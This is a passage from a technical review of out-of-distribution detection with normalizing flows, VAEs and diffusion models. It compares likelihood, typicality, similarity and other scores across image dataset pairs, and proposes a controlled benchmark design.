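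Kamkari and colleagues also use the flows' own samples to argue that poor fit does not cause the reversal. A flow trained on MNIST gave FashionMNIST images higher likelihoods than its own generated digits, so likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.007. The two-threshold rule raised the AUROC to 0.999. A model fits its own samples perfectly by construction, so a reversal can evidently occur without any error in fit.

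But the same flow's likelihood separated real MNIST digits from FashionMNIST with an AUROC of 1.000. Real digits must therefore have much higher likelihoods than generated ones, whereas a well-fitted model would give both the same distribution of likelihoods. The experiment is good evidence that dimension is useful, but it doesn't show whether the reversal would still occur in a model that fitted real images properly.

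The dimension account is also similar to the entropy account of Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem. For a Gaussian, narrowing one direction from width $\sigma$ to $\epsilon$ lowers the entropy by $\log(\sigma/\epsilon)$, so low-dimensional data tend to have low entropy. The accounts differ in practice because entropy is a property of a whole distribution, while a detector can estimate dimension for a single input.

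### The cost of a full Jacobian

The estimator needs every singular value of the Jacobian, and flows are fast because they avoid such calculations. For a colour image of 32 × 32 pixels, the Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries. Cao and colleagues note that in a continuous flow even the exact trace requires a separate derivative calculation for each dimension. The usual random estimate of the trace avoids this but does not give the individual singular values, which take additional time to compute, growing roughly as $D^3$. Layer-wise parameter gradients need only one backward pass through the network.

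Later research has looked for estimators of local dimension that are more accurate or need less computation. One approach adds Gaussian noise to the data and measures how fast the log-density changes as the noise increases, since noise blurs thin regions faster than thick ones. *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* (2025) notes that LIDL, an early version for flows, requires several models trained at different noise levels. FLIPD needs only one diffusion model, which already handles many noise levels. *A Geometric View of Data Complexity* (2024) found that, on synthetic data, FLIPD ranked points perfectly by dimension, while the other model-based estimators ranked them poorly. The ranking is what matters for OOD detection. *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models* (2025) points out that the original proof that FLIPD is correct covered only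 flat surfaces.

For VAEs, Kamkari and colleagues suggest using the rank of the decoder's Jacobian, but they did not test it. This Jacobian has only one column per latent dimension, so it would take much less computation. However, the estimated dimension could not exceed the number of latent dimensions, and it would describe the decoder's output, which may look very different from the input when the input is OOD.

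## How the statistics compare on the same models and data

Most of the results so far come from separate papers, so a difference between two statistics may be due to the models used. Kim and Yoon avoided much of this problem by computing six likelihood-based scores from the same models. They trained one residual flow (ResFlow) on each of six image datasets and tested five pairs of datasets in both directions.

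### Six scores from the same flows

Besides the plain likelihood, they tested the file-size correction with PNG, the likelihood ratio with a background model, and typicality rules for the latent vector's length ("latent typicality") and for the likelihood ("likelihood typicality"). The sixth score is Osada and colleagues' Gaussian mixture over latent log-density and file size, here with PNG. The AUROCs were:

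| Dataset pair | Likelihood | File-size correction | Latent typicality | Likelihood typicality | Likelihood ratio | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.026 | 0.794 | 0.934 | 0.887 | 0.851 | 0.892 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.028 | 0.733 | 0.923 | 0.878 | 0.795 | 0.855 |
| CelebA to SVHN | 0.016 | 0.800 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.446 | 0.933 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.635 | 0.625 | 0.378 | 0.363 | 0.702 | 0.405 |
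| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.880 | 0.881 | 0.207 | 0.770 | 0.972 | 0.849 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 0.991 | 0.990 | 0.994 | 0.964 | 0.993 |
| SVHN to CIFAR-100 | 0.995 | 0.989 | 0.983 | 0.989 | 0.942 | 0.990 |
| SVHN to CelebA | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| CelebA to CIFAR-10 | 0.582 | 0.574 | 0.597 | 0.608 | 0.183 | 0.685 |
| MNIST to FashionMNIST | 0.979 | 0.341 | 0.006 | 0.969 | 0.087 | 0.992 |

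No score is best on every pair. Five of the six come first on at least one pair, and all six fall below 0.5 on at least one. The mixture has the highest average, 0.859, compared with 0.841 for likelihood typicality and 0.613 for the plain likelihood. But on CIFAR-10 to CelebA, the mixture scores 0.405, while the plain likelihood scores 0.635.

In the first three rows, reversing the likelihood would give at least 0.972, more than any of the corrected scores. With the corrections, a developer doesn't need to know whether out-of-distribution data gets higher or lower likelihoods, but some of the signal is lost.

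The 0.006 for latent typicality in the last row also shows that the statistic separates the two datasets almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. The lengths of the latent vectors for MNIST test images must be further from $\sqrt D$ than those for FashionMNIST images. The rule takes $\sqrt D$ from theory, and this flow evidently does not produce latent vectors of that length for digits. The mixture instead learns the usual latent density from training images and scores 0.992, although file size may account for part of that score.

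Kim and Yoon repeated the comparison with Glow, and several scores changed sharply. The likelihood ratio fell from 0.964 to 0.108 on SVHN to CIFAR-10 and rose from 0.087 to 0.988 on MNIST to FashionMNIST. Likelihood typicality fell from 0.887 to 0.493 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN, although two other groups had measured about 0.87 on that pair with their own Glows. Overfitting is one possible cause of this last drop, since Kim and Yoon trained their Glow for 300 epochs. Overfitting can give training images higher likelihoods than held-out ones. If the typicality score uses the training average, that average would then move closer to the likelihoods of SVHN images.

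None of the six scores uses the log-determinant term on its own, so the results cannot show whether that term is more informative than the latent density.

### SPEM and the similarity-only baseline

Kim and Yoon's own detector, SPEM (Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation), grew out of their experiment with noisy SVHN images. It adds noise to every image, and more of it to images that look unlike the training data:

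$$\text{score}(x)=\log p(x+\varepsilon),\qquad \varepsilon\sim\mathcal N\big(0,\;\alpha^2(1-\lambda(x))^2 I\big)$$

Here $\lambda(x)$ is the highest cosine similarity between the features of $x$ and those of any training image. The features come from ResNet-152, an image classifier already trained on ImageNet, and SPEM clips unusually large feature values. With $\alpha=0.4$ and pixel values between 0 and 1, an image with a similarity of 0.9 receives noise of standard deviation 0.04, and an image with a similarity of 0.6 receives noise of standard deviation 0.16.

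A variant, SPEM-noise, discards the image and gives the flow only the noise. Kim and Yoon also tested the similarity $\lambda$ alone, without any flow, and $k$-nearest neighbours ($k$-NN), another detector that measures closeness to training images in the ResNet features. On six of the ten pairs, all four methods scored above 0.998. The AUROCs on the other four were:

| Dataset pair | SPEM | SPEM-noise | Similarity alone | $k$-NN |
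|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to SVHN | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.971 |
| CIFAR-100 to SVHN | 0.936 | 0.946 | 0.953 | 0.867 |
| CIFAR-10 to CelebA | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 | 0.993 |
| FashionMNIST to MNIST | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 | 0.945 |

SPEM clearly beats the plain likelihood, but so does similarity alone, which matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs and is behind by 0.0003 on the other. It is therefore unclear what the generative model adds. Kim and Yoon do not claim that SPEM beats similarity. They regard the plain likelihood on the same flow as the proper comparison, because the pretrained network gives SPEM information that the other scores lack.

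The success of SPEM-noise has been taken as evidence that a flow's likelihood depends mainly on entropy and not on what an image shows. That may be true of the flow, but SPEM-noise detects out-of-distribution images through their similarity to the training data, which sets the strength of the noise. At a given strength, the length of a noise vector with 3,072 coordinates has a standard deviation of only about 1.3% of its mean, so the length indicates the strength and therefore the similarity. As long as the flow gives stronger noise a lower likelihood, it will rank images in almost the same order as the similarity does.

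Kim and Yoon's theory also helps explain why discarding the image can improve detection. Let $C$ be the average likelihood advantage of ID images over OOD images before any noise is added. Under their smoothness assumptions, and with weak enough noise, discarding the image changes this advantage by about $-C$. When OOD images have the higher average likelihood, $C$ is negative, so discarding the image increases the ID images' advantage.

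One experiment replaced the similarity with random numbers that carried a weaker signal, to test whether the flow can add anything. The numbers averaged 0.65 for ID images and 0.60 for OOD images, with a standard deviation of 0.05, and had an AUROC of about 0.76 alone. When these numbers set the noise level, SPEM scored 0.816 on SVHN to CIFAR-10, 0.819 on SVHN to CIFAR-100 and 0.785 on SVHN to CelebA. The numbers had no connection with individual images, so the improvement must have come from the flow.

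The plain likelihood already scores at least 0.995 on all three pairs. The flow did contribute, but SPEM lost most of its signal by adding noise. CIFAR-10 to SVHN would be a harder test, because the likelihood is higher for the SVHN images and could lower SPEM's score below that of the weakened similarity.

In another test, Kim and Yoon used real similarities on MNIST-C, a set of digits with 15 kinds of corruption. SPEM beat similarity on nine corruptions, by at most 0.009 AUROC, and lost on four, by at most 0.020. They note that similarity tends to do better on geometric changes such as rotation, which barely alter entropy. Both methods were weak on these changes, with AUROCs between 0.62 and 0.79.

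The flow also seems to contribute little to SPEM's lead over $k$-NN on the first two pairs in the table. Without feature clipping, SPEM scored 0.954 and 0.847 on those pairs, below $k$-NN.

Simple detectors on pretrained features do well in a much wider set of tests. Doorenbos, Sznitman and Márquez-Neila (2021), in *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ran 73 experiments and found that most popular unsupervised methods could not consistently beat one such detector. It computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the training features $f$ at several layers of a pretrained network, and adds up the Mahalanobis distances

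$$\sqrt{(f-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(f-\mu)}$$

over the layers. This distance gives most weight to directions in which the training data hardly vary. One might suspect that ImageNet features work only because the test images resemble ImageNet photographs, but Doorenbos and colleagues found them useful on medical scans too.

A generative model is easier to justify where no suitable pretrained network exists, as with most tabular data. It can also help on images. On the FashionMNIST to MNIST pair, the likelihood ratio scored 0.972 and similarity scored 0.945. None of the six flow scores beat similarity on the other nine pairs.

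### What distorts comparisons between papers

Resizing images can create a difference between datasets that has nothing to do with what the images show. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* (Heng, Thiery and Soh, 2024) describes DiffPath, a detector that measures the speed and curvature of an image's path to noise under a diffusion model. Their ImageNet model takes images of 64 × 64 pixels. On CIFAR-10 to CelebA, they got an AUROC of 0.999 when they enlarged only the CIFAR-10 images. The AUROC was 0.502 when they first shrank the CelebA images to 32 × 32 and then enlarged both sets, so that both were equally blurred. The average AUROC over 12 dataset pairs fell from 0.942 to 0.850.

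Their main results table lists the corrected 0.502 next to 0.995 for DoSE, a figure that Morningstar and colleagues obtained with their own image preparation and models. A version of DoSE scored 0.432 on the same pair of datasets with Bomatter and colleagues' continuous flow model. The table is therefore not enough to determine which of the two methods better distinguishes faces from CIFAR-10 photographs.

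The choice of model can matter just as much. The file-size correction has given these AUROCs on four kinds of model:

| Model | CIFAR-10 to SVHN | SVHN to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual flow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.794 | 0.991 |
| Glow (Kim and Yoon) | 0.872 | 0.527 |
| Continuous flow (Bomatter and colleagues) | 0.782 | 0.729 |
| Diffusion model (Heng and colleagues) | 0.921 | 0.080 |

A likely reason is that the correction subtracts the whole file size, regardless of how strongly the model's likelihood depends on complexity. Suppose CIFAR-10 images compress to files that are 1 bit per dimension larger than those of SVHN images. If their negative log-likelihood under a model trained on SVHN is 2 bits per dimension higher, the corrected score is 1 bit higher for CIFAR-10 and correctly marks it as out-of-distribution. If it is only 0.5 bits higher, the corrected score is 0.5 bits lower for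 CIFAR-10, which wrongly ranks it as more in-distribution than SVHN.

Even the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts a model's parameters during training, can change which method performs best. Bergamin and colleagues trained two Glows on FashionMNIST with different optimisers, and both reached similar likelihoods. On MNIST, the score statistic alone was best for the Glow trained with RMSProp. Fisher's method was best for the one trained with Adam, and typicality scored 0.699, compared with 0.481 under RMSProp.

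Confidence intervals usually leave out this kind of variation. Bomatter and colleagues give DoSE a 95% interval of 0.796 to 0.808 on CIFAR-10 to SVHN. They calculated it by resampling the test images, so it doesn't measure how much the result would change with a newly trained model. Morningstar and colleagues got 0.973 from their Glow models, using the same three statistics and the same kind of second-stage density.

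Choosing settings on the test data inflates results further. Suppose a researcher tries ten equally good settings whose measured AUROCs vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of the ten AUROCs will be about 0.08 too high on average. Huang and colleagues reported the best of many VAE configurations, and Kamkari and colleagues chose thresholds using OOD images.

Kim and Yoon were more careful, using one value of $\alpha$ for all ten pairs on each type of flow, but they examined its effect on those same pairs. They also chose ResNet-152 because it usually did better than two smaller networks. On FashionMNIST to MNIST, SPEM scored 0.964 with ResNet-50, 0.862 with ResNet-101 and 0.921 with ResNet-152, so even the choice of network can change the score by more than the differences between methods.

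### Kinds of dataset pair

An average over dataset pairs depends heavily on which pairs a benchmark contains. Four kinds are worth keeping apart.

On easy pairs, such as SVHN as training data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, OOD images have lower likelihoods, and the plain likelihood detects them almost perfectly. Corrections have little room to improve on this, so these pairs are mainly useful for checking whether a correction makes detection worse.

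On reversed pairs, such as CIFAR-10 to SVHN, the likelihood separates the two groups well but is higher for the out-of-distribution data. A method's high AUROC on these pairs may therefore mean only that it no longer depends on the direction. In Kim and Yoon's table, likelihood typicality averages 0.905 on the three clearly reversed pairs, compared with 0.023 for the likelihood. On the four easy pairs, typicality averages 0.988 and the likelihood 0.992. Which of the two looks better on a benchmark therefore depends largely on the share of reversed pairs in it.

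In overlapping pairs, the two datasets look very different but have similar likelihoods. CIFAR-10 and CelebA are an example, whichever one the model is trained on. These pairs are the best test of whether another statistic contains information that the likelihood lacks, provided the images were prepared the same way.

Detection is hardest when the two datasets are nearly identical. On CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, every score that Bergamin and colleagues tested was between 0.51 and 0.60, whether the model was a PixelCNN++, a Glow or a hierarchical VAE. Testing two images at a time raised the best result only to 0.63. The diffusion-based detectors in Heng and colleagues' comparison ranged from 0.52 to 0.62, but they also list one energy-based model at 0.83. Kim and Yoon's ten pairs include no near-identical datasets, so their results do not show whether similarity would do better.

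It is debatable whether CIFAR-100 images should count as OOD for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Doorenbos and colleagues propose that an image is OOD if it breaks an invariant, a property that stays constant throughout the training data. Their benchmark does not treat CIFAR-100 as OOD in this case.

Invariants also help explain the results on flipped images. Cars and animals in CIFAR-10 face both ways, so a mirrored photograph breaks no obvious invariant, and every method in Morningstar and colleagues' table has an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.507 on them. Faces in CelebA are nearly always upright, and DoSE detects upside-down ones with an AUROC of at least 0.983. But the AUROC for upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs is at most 0.533, so the statistics miss a real difference that a person would recognise in many of them.

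Whether a pair shows a reversal also depends on the model. FashionMNIST to MNIST is a standard example of reversal. Likelihood scored 0.197 and 0.122 on it with Bergamin and colleagues' two Glow models, but 0.736 with Kim and Yoon's. SVHN appears in six of Kim and Yoon's ten pairs, so a peculiarity of its house-number images could affect most of their results.

### An experiment that would isolate the statistic

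A fair test would change one thing at a time. For each training dataset, researchers would train several VAEs and several types of flow, with about five runs of each. For every test image, they would save the likelihood from both kinds of model, the rate, distortion and posterior entropy from the VAEs, and the latent density and log-determinant from the flows. All comparisons would use these saved values, so no statistic could benefit from a better model.

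Each statistic would then go through the same three rules:

1. A one-sided rule, with the direction fixed before anyone looks at OOD data.
2. A second-stage density of one standard type, fitted to held-out ID images.
3. The best cut for a known OOD distribution, learned from half of the ID and OOD images and tested on the other half.

The third rule measures how much signal a statistic contains, and the second measures how much of that signal a developer without OOD data can use. The likelihood of Kim and Yoon's Glow shows why both are necessary. On CIFAR-10 to SVHN, reversing the likelihood gives 0.919, but the typicality rule gives 0.493, so the likelihood contains plenty of signal that the typicality rule does not use. A statistic that scored near 0.5 under the third rule would contain almost no signal.

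The next step is to score the likelihood and combinations of statistics with the same type of second-stage density. If latent density and log-determinant together beat the likelihood in that test, the gain comes from separating the two terms. The comparisons of DoSE with a one-sided likelihood rule and a typicality rule cannot show this, because they change both the statistics and the rule. Bomatter and colleagues changed only the rule when they scored their own two statistics with DoSE's kernel densities.

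The comparison should include all four kinds of pair, in both directions where possible, with separate results for each kind. Researchers would choose settings such as latent size or compressor using datasets excluded from the final test. They would also shrink and re-enlarge some ID images to check whether a detector is responding to blur. Every table should include three baselines: file size alone, similarity alone, and a density model trained on pretrained features, such as the diffusion model trained on ResNet-18 features in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025). Comparing the density model with a simple distance on the same features would show what density estimation adds.

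Part of this design already exists outside image benchmarks. For brain recordings, Bomatter and Gouk use one flow architecture for all their generative scores.

The computation is manageable. Bomatter and colleagues needed about 20 hours on one GPU to train a continuous flow, and six minutes to compute 1,000 likelihoods. With six datasets and five runs of each, training 30 such flows would take about 600 GPU hours. Scoring 10,000 images from every dataset with every flow would add about 180 hours. Once the statistics are saved, trying another rule or combination takes almost no computation.
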